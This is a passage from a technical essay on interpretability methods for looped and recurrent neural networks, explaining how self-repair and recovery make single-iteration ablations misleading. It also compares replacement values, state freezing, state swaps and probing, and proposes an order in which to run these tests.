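More than one explanation can apply to the same network. Wang and Reid tried to change Ouro's answers by replacing one concept, such as a country, with another. This worked in 38% of cases when they made the replacement throughout loops 2 to 4, in 21% when they made it only in loop 2, and in 25% when they made it only in loop 4. The single-loop rates are similar, but the failures had different causes.

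After a replacement in loop 2, the new answer typically rose to seventh place among the model's candidate words by the end of that loop. In the failed cases, the later loops then rebuilt the original answer, which returned to first place while the new one fell to 44th. Loop 4 is the last loop, so no later loop could rebuild the original answer after a replacement there. The original answer was already firmly in first place by then, and the replacement typically lifted the new one only to 11th. Wang and Reid could not have distinguished these two failures if they had recorded only the final answers.

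### When one iteration does matter

If a single-iteration ablation changes the answer, the component affected the state at that iteration and later iterations didn't undo the change in time. However, the size of the effect is a poor measure of the component's importance.

One reason is that some contributions recover more slowly than others. Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, and its answer depends on both. At each iteration, it replaces a with 0.5a + 0.5x and b with 0.99b + 0.01x, and a separate component supplies x for each number. With x = 1, both numbers settle at 1. Removing a's component for one iteration then lowers a by 0.5, while removing b's lowers b by 0.01. A researcher who measured these drops immediately would conclude that a's component is 50 times as important.

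Ten iterations later, a is too low by 0.0005 and b by 0.009, so b's supplier now seems about 18 times as important as a's. Permanently disabling either supplier sends the number it supplies to 0.

The timing of an ablation can also produce a positive result. Wang and Reid removed the ten directions that best reconstructed Huginn's state from different parts of the run. Removing them near the end left none of 28 answers correct, and removing them from earlier parts as well left one. Removing them only from the part before the last left 27 correct. Yet Huginn often reaches the relevant concept within two or three iterations, and the concept remains readable in the state for the rest of the run. The late ablation did more damage because few iterations remained to repair it.

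In an agent, this would bias a single-iteration test towards components that act just before a move. A component that computes the plan many iterations earlier would tend to look unimportant, because the network has time to recover from the ablation before the move. A researcher looking for learned planning would therefore be most likely to miss the components that do it.

The value that replaces the real activation can also disrupt the model by itself. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablations can create combinations of activations that no input would produce, and that models may respond to them erratically.

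A larger ablation does not always do more damage. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for the smallest group of components whose removal changes a transformer's prediction. For 11 to 28% of predictions, removing some larger group restored the original prediction after a smaller removal had changed it. A component can therefore seem essential in one ablation but unnecessary in another that also disables its neighbours.

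### Does a null result still show something true?

A null result does show that the network didn't need what the component contributed at that iteration. This can be useful to an engineer who wants to skip some computations to save time, or to know whether a brief hardware fault would spoil the answer.

But the network may still need the component. If a committee approves a proposal by seven votes to two, the proposal would still have passed with any one of the seven supporters absent, but it would have failed with all of them absent. Similarly, the corridor planner still works if the copying rule is skipped in any one sweep, as long as enough sweeps follow, but it fails if the rule is skipped in every sweep.

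The narrower claim also depends on when the ablation took place. A null result at iteration 10 of 50 doesn't show that the component is unnecessary at iteration 49. A researcher would have to ablate each iteration separately, including the last, to conclude that no single iteration's contribution is needed.

A null result is mostly evidence about the network rather than the component. If a researcher already knows that a network is path independent and has time to recover, they can predict a null result before testing another component. If they don't know this, a null result after severe damage is evidence of recovery, and so is a long series of null results from components that have large effects when disabled permanently.

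A null result can also count against a hypothesis about memory. If a network computed its answer once and then stored it, erasing the stored answer should do lasting damage. If the answer comes back, it must come from somewhere else, such as a second copy or the input. A null result can therefore help show whether the network depends on what it stored at a particular iteration, but not which components carry out the computation, which is what researchers usually want to know when they use ablation to study planning.

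### Self-repair in ordinary language models

Ablations can also have misleadingly small effects in transformers that run each layer only once. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 1,200 prompts that tested factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they disable the layer and let later layers respond.

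They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because disabling a layer might also break later layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. For instance, when they disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some later layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

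Earlier researchers had suggested that this behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout. They also observed that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so a small effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda extended this work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a word's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

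Part of this repair came from the models rescaling their state before the readout, not from a backup component. Disabling a head often makes the state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. In many layers, this offset around 30% of the head's direct effect on average.

Another part came from neurons that oppose earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Disabling the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. No component has replaced the head's contribution, even though the result looks like 70% repair.

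*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of fixed opposition explains much of what researchers have called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons while measuring the contributions of 81 later units, such as individual neurons.

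The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears should contribute little until then and more afterwards. Of these units, 52 worked against the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. The opposition was therefore present before any ablation, and weakening the signal reduced it.

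Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence for fixed opposition in these two tasks, but it may not extend to others, such as writing longer text. In the true-or-false task, the researchers chose units that promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the share of opposing units may differ elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in one model. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the existing suppression almost disappeared.

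In these models, each component runs once, so any compensation has to come from elsewhere in the network. This compensation is usually incomplete, so an ablation still provides some information. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components are much more important than the rest, so researchers can often identify them even if self-repair hides much of their effect. In a path-independent network, however, the disabled component runs again at the next iteration with its weights intact. Given enough iterations, the effect of ablating even the most important component can disappear completely.

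Separate layers can also recompute information, so the difference is not absolute. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports altering the signal for how far away objects are in an ordinary vision transformer. After the change at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% remained four layers later, as later layers partly overwrote the signal and recomputed it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that ordinary transformers might behave this way because each layer may refine a draft of the answer held in the current state. If a head fails to do its part, the state still reflects the missing work, and a later head can do it. In support, they found that some backup heads start copying names when given the state that the main heads normally read. But they note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous word, don't seem to have backups.

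McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that produces it in the intact network or one of those that compensate after an ablation. When a looped network recovers by running the disabled component again, the same component does both.

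## Which experiments can tell recovery from irrelevance?

To tell recovery from irrelevance, an experimenter has to either stop the network from recovering or watch it while it recovers. The easiest way is to start with a single-iteration ablation, repeat it at different starting times, extend it over more iterations, and read the answer after every iteration instead of only at the end.

### When to ablate, for how long, and when to look

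In the six-cell corridor, each cell copies 0.9 times the value of its right-hand neighbour, and cell 1 settles at 0.590. Suppose an experimenter cuts only the link from cell 4 to cell 3, and only during sweep t. Cell 3 drops to 0. In the next sweep cell 3 returns to normal, but cell 2 has copied the 0, and one sweep later cell 1 copies it too. Cell 1 is therefore wrong only at sweep t+2, and it is right again at t+3. If the cut lasts d sweeps, cell 1 is wrong for d sweeps, again starting at t+2. The table shows the value in cell 1:

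| Length of the cut | t+1 | t+2 | t+3 | t+4 | t+6 | t+7 | t+10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sweep | 0.590 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| 2 sweeps | 0.590 | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| 3 sweeps | 0.590 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| 5 sweeps | 0.590 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Permanent | 0.590 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the experimenter always reads the answer at sweep 50, a one-sweep cut matters only at sweep 48. Testing one-sweep cuts at sweeps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 would miss it. Cutting the link in consecutive ten-sweep blocks also takes five runs, but it can't miss the effect because the blocks cover every sweep. Only the block from 41 to 50 changes the answer, and shorter cuts inside that block then find sweep 48. Cutting the unread tally has no effect in any block. The sweep at which a cut matters also shows how far a component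 is from the readout. For example, the link from cell 6 to cell 5 matters only at sweep 46.

This test can't detect duplicates, because cutting one of two identical links has no effect, no matter when the cut is made or how long it lasts. Long cuts can also give misleading results if the network has several attractors. For example, suppose the cube-root rule has settled at 1 and an experimenter subtracts 0.5 after each iteration. If the experimenter stops after four iterations, the state is 0.05 and returns to 1. After five it is −0.14 and ends at −1, so the answer stays wrong even though the block is back to normal.

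Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, varied when a perturbation began in a trained network, HRM. HRM's slower module updates a high-level state, and its faster module updates a low-level state. The readout takes the answer from the high-level state. They ran HRM for 16 steps, each with several updates of both states. Without a perturbation, it filled in 81.8% of Sudoku cells correctly. Zeroing the high-level state at the first step lowered this accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and zeroing it at the last step lowered it by 26.

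They interpret the increase as evidence that the high-level state gradually accumulates the solution. But a later ablation also leaves fewer steps for recovery, which would produce the same trend. An experimenter could separate these explanations by always reading the answer the same number of steps after the ablation, running the network past step 16 where necessary.

Some networks show the opposite trend, with an early disturbance mattering more than a late one. This can happen if a network commits to an attractor early on. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes adding noise to the state of recursive Sudoku solvers in runs that would otherwise have failed. The noise rescued far fewer runs if it came after the first two steps.

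### Ablating at every iteration

A sustained ablation is the most direct test of whether the network needs a component, because it leaves no normal iteration in which the network could recover. The ablation should start at the first iteration, since a network that has already stored its plan may no longer need the component that built it.

The two kinds of ablation can give very different results. Rodrigues and Kang found that zeroing HRM's low-level state at any one of the steps they tested lowered Sudoku accuracy by at most 1 point. Zeroing it at every step lowered accuracy by 19.3 points, to 62.5% of cells correct, about the same as a non-recurrent transformer they trained for comparison. From the single-step results alone, a researcher would have concluded that the low-level state was unimportant.

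The main objection to sustained ablation is that it can push activations outside the range that occurred in training. If performance then collapses completely, the component did not necessarily carry the plan, because the network might fail on any activations that unusual. In a recurrent network the problem can compound, because each iteration starts from the unusual state the last one produced.

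*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes a language model that feeds hidden states back into itself while it reasons. The researchers changed these states at every such step, on problems that the model normally solved. Replacing the states with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Random vectors of the same length reduced it by only 9.5 points, and skipping the step reduced it by 19. The random vectors contained no more information about the problem than the zeros did, so the zeros themselves, rather than the loss of information, caused most of the drop to 33.3%.

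The HRM result is open to the same doubt. When Rodrigues and Kang froze the low-level state from a given step on, accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps the state's contents after its first updates are enough for the rest of the run, or perhaps constant zeros disrupt the other module. Supplying another puzzle's low-level state at every step would help distinguish these explanations.

However, the objection applies only to positive results. If a network still solves its problems when a component is replaced with zeros at every iteration, the null result is more convincing because zeros are unusual values.

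An experimenter can also test whether a collapse is specific to the ablated component. Taufeeque and colleagues used other channels of the Sokoban agent as controls, and Wang and Reid used random directions in looped language models. Wang and Reid also avoided a long ablation in Huginn by removing the direction of a question's main concept only near the end of the run. This left 17 of 28 answers correct, the same number as removing it throughout. A late ablation gives the network little time to recover or to drift into unfamiliar states.

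### What to put in place of the real activation

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it has no special meaning for most components. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, both methods remove the information that varies between inputs but keep whatever is constant.

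Suppose the goal in the corridor can be in cell 4, 5 or 6. The settled value of cell 3 is then 0.9, 0.81 or 0.729, with a mean of 0.813. If an experimenter holds cell 3 at this mean, the values of cells 1 and 2 no longer reflect the distance to the goal, but they still rise to the right, so an agent there still walks in the correct direction. If the experimenter holds cell 3 at zero, cells 1 and 2 are both 0 and the agent has no direction to follow. The mean preserves the direction because the direction is the same for all three goals, so someone who used only the mean might wrongly conclude that cell 3 plays no part in choosing it.

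Replacing a component's output with its mean can also produce an unnatural value. If the component outputs −1 on half of the problems and 1 on the other half, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. A later layer that squares this output normally receives 1, and still does after resampling, but it receives 0 after mean ablation. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling "probably the most principled" choice because every replacement value occurs naturally. They note that zeros are usually outside the normal range unless training included randomly skipped layers.

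The replacement value that does the most damage depends on the network. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than means. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the neuron's most common value instead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes a constant chosen by optimisation, which other researchers describe as the one that minimises the model's loss. This gives the network its best chance of working without the component, so any remaining damage is harder to attribute to a badly chosen constant.

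More recent work compares several replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros in its main experiments and then repeated them with means. Ahmad and colleagues place all replacement values on a single scale, which they call the dose. Take two statements that differ only in whether they are true. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true one and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, the dose is +1 at an activation of 3, 0 at the midpoint of 2, and −1 at 1. Zeroing the neuron therefore gives a dose of −2, which pushes the activation past its value for "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true". Measuring the effect at several doses between +1 and −1 avoids this mistake and keeps the activation in its natural range.

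None of these comparisons covers a component that runs at every iteration. For such a component, the experimenter also has to choose which iteration the replacement activation comes from, because activations can look quite different midway through a computation than after it has settled. A reasonable rule would be to run a second problem alongside the first and, at each iteration, take the component's activation from the same iteration of the second run. Drawing from a new problem at every iteration would give a sequence of activations that no single run produces. In the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues instead recomputed the ablated channels from the previous observation to keep their activations closer to those in training.

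### Removing weights instead of activations

In a network that repeats a block, deleting a weight is a sustained ablation because every iteration uses the same weights. It can also be more selective than zeroing a channel's activation, which removes everything the channel does, since zeroing one kernel removes only one channel's influence on another. Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed kernels to test the competition between routes.

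A convolution uses the same weights at every position. All five links in the corridor share the weight 0.9, so deleting it removes the whole copying rule. Cutting only the link from cell 4 to cell 3 requires intervening on activations.

The choice of replacement seems to matter less for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights in a language model with the mean of their whole matrix had almost the same effect as zeroing them, because these means were tiny. Either replacement can still produce unnatural activations, so the main objection remains. The experimenter should also check whether the altered network still settles, because settling on a wrong answer is a different failure from having a state that grows without limit.

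### Holding the state still

Holding a component at its current value preserves its information and only prevents further updates, so it tests whether the network still needs those updates. Holding cell 3 of the settled corridor at 0.729 changes nothing, although the cell is essential. Its role becomes visible when the experimenter also moves the goal to cell 5, because cell 1 then stays at 0.590 instead of rising to 0.656.

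*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to looped transformers that simulated Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a few internal states, and each symbol it reads determines its next state and an output. Given a machine's rules and 32 symbols, the transformers had to produce the state and output after each symbol. The answer for symbol k first became correct at loop k.

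The researchers froze each symbol's vector as soon as its answer was correct and let the others keep changing. Without freezing, one group of models had 100% accuracy on the last symbol, and still had 99.8% at loop 64. With freezing, accuracy fell to 4.1%. Freezing each vector two loops later restored it to 99.8%. In another group of models, a single missed update at the first position lowered accuracy at the third position to 68%.

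They found the same in a maze network that Bansal and colleagues had released. It solved all 32 of their 9 × 9 test mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. When they froze each pixel's state at the iteration where its answer last changed, the network solved none. It solved 28 when they waited two more iterations before freezing, and all 32 when they waited four. Storing each pixel's answer outside the network at the iteration where it last changed also gave 32 correct solutions, so the answers were already right by then. A test of recovery therefore can't assume that the state behind a correct answer is complete.

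The freezing test has its own weakness. Zhou and colleagues note that a changing state might carry information about timing or order, which freezing would also remove. The failure therefore shows that later positions need the updates, but it doesn't show what the updates contribute.

### Inserting a state from another problem

Damaging something in a network shows at most that the network needs it. Inserting a state from another problem can show what that state contains, because the experimenter can predict the new answer, and a network that is merely disrupted would be very unlikely to produce it.

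Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that had the same machine and the same last 24 symbols, but different earlier symbols that left the machine in different states. At loop 8, they replaced the vector for symbol 8 with the one from the other run. In each of ten models, for all 237 pairs whose correct continuations differed, every state and output for symbols 9 to 32 then matched the other run. They left out pairs with identical continuations because a model that ignored the swap would have passed those. As a control, they copied vectors back into their own run, which changed no predictions.

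This is very strong evidence that the vector determines the rest of the computation, although other vectors might determine it equally well. The result depended on timing, because these models compute the state after symbol 8 at exactly loop 8.

If a swap has no effect, the network may have recomputed its answer, as the maze solvers with recall did. Receiving the input at every iteration doesn't guarantee this recovery. HRM also receives the whole puzzle repeatedly, but when Rodrigues and Kang replaced its high-level state with one from another Sudoku at step 4, accuracy fell by 60.6 points. The output moved towards the other puzzle's solution and overwrote some of the given digits. In the early steps, HRM recovered much better when the state was replaced with zeros than when it was replaced with another puzzle's state.

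The same was true on mazes. Zeroing the low-level state at one step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, while inserting another maze's low-level state reduced it by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onward. A researcher who used only zeros would have greatly underestimated this state's role.

### Watching the plan after the damage

A probe that reads the plan after every iteration can distinguish a plan that never changed from one that disappeared and came back, and can show when it returned. Wang and Reid tracked Ouro's answers from loop to loop in this way.

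They also tracked Huginn's answer while withholding the input from the eighth of 16 iterations onward. The correct word had a median rank of 11 among the model's candidates through iteration 7. It fell to 2,749 at iteration 8 and soon reached about 40,000, no better than chance. When they instead switched to another prompt, the old answer faded within about two iterations and the new one ranked near first within about four. Measuring the rank at each iteration shows how long recovery takes, which testing only the final answer can't.

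Another kind of tracking compares the whole state with that of an undisturbed run. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in recursive puzzle solvers, disturbances carried by the high-level state faded more slowly from cycle to cycle.

Probes can mislead in both directions. A probe trained on undisturbed states may fail on damaged ones and miss a plan that is still there in an altered form. The method Wang and Reid used can't detect information that isn't currently influencing the next word. It also reads Huginn's state reliably only within about two iterations of the point they calibrated it for.

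Information that a probe can read may play no role in the computation. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes on HRM's states that detected violations of Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy. Removing the directions that the probes used did no more harm than removing random ones. HRM may still use the information, because other directions may also encode it.

### Measuring path independence, and comparing networks

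Before testing any component, a researcher can use the AA score to check whether a single-iteration ablation could detect anything. The researcher should measure the score using plain iteration, with only as many iterations as would remain after the ablation. If the score is still high, the ablation has almost no power. The score is less useful if the ablation produces states unlike those used to measure the score.

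Comparing two networks can also reveal recovery. Suppose a path-independent and a path-dependent network have learned the same task, and disabling their input layer at every iteration makes both fail. If disabling it at just one iteration makes only the path-dependent network fail, the other probably recovered. The comparison requires matching components, but channel 12 in one network has no particular relation to channel 12 in another. It therefore works best for parts that the design defines, such as the input layer, or for large random groups of channels.

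Bansal and colleagues compared networks with and without recall, but disturbed the whole state rather than individual components. Zhou and colleagues made the closest comparison of networks with the same design, varying only which answers counted during training. One version had kept 22.3% of its final answers by loop 64 and the other 99.8%, yet early freezing made both fail almost completely. They didn't vary the starting state, so they can't tell whether either version is path independent.

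### An order for the tests

Measuring path independence should come first, because it determines how much a single-iteration ablation can show. A sustained ablation should come next, before the timing tests, which take many more runs and are mainly useful for components that the network turns out to depend on.

| Order | Test | Carried out on recurrent networks? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure path independence and recovery time | Yes, but as a preliminary to ablating components it is a proposal |
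| 2 | Ablate at every iteration, or remove weights, with random parts as a control | Yes; taking replacements from a second run, iteration by iteration, is a proposal |
| 3 | Vary start, duration and reading time | Start only, in HRM and looped language models; all three together is a proposal |
| 4 | Hold the state, or insert one from another problem | Yes |
| 5 | Track the plan after the damage | Yes in looped language models; after damage at a single tick in the Sokoban agent, a proposal |
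| 6 | Repeat on a path-dependent network | For the whole state only; for single components, a proposal |

The second and third tests together give most of the answer:

| Ablated at every iteration | Ablated at one iteration | What a researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Effect only shortly before the reading | The network needs the component and recovers if it misses one iteration |
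| Large effect | No effect at any iteration | No single contribution matters, but losing all of them does, unless the replacement value itself caused the collapse |
| No effect | No effect at any iteration | The component is unused on these problems or has a duplicate; disabling several components together can tell which |
| No effect | Some effect | The network can adapt to a steady absence but not to a sudden change |
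| Any result | Lasting effect from an early ablation | The network did not recover from this change; it may have lost stored information or moved to another attractor |

HRM's low-level state on Sudoku fits the second row, which is why the choice of replacement value matters so much there.

To say that a component carries the plan, a researcher also needs evidence about its content. Taufeeque and colleagues provide some for the Sokoban agent's path channels. When they edited the channels for box and agent movements, the agent took the alternative action the researchers had chosen in 88.1% of cases. This test measured only the next move, so it is weaker evidence about plans that extend many moves ahead.
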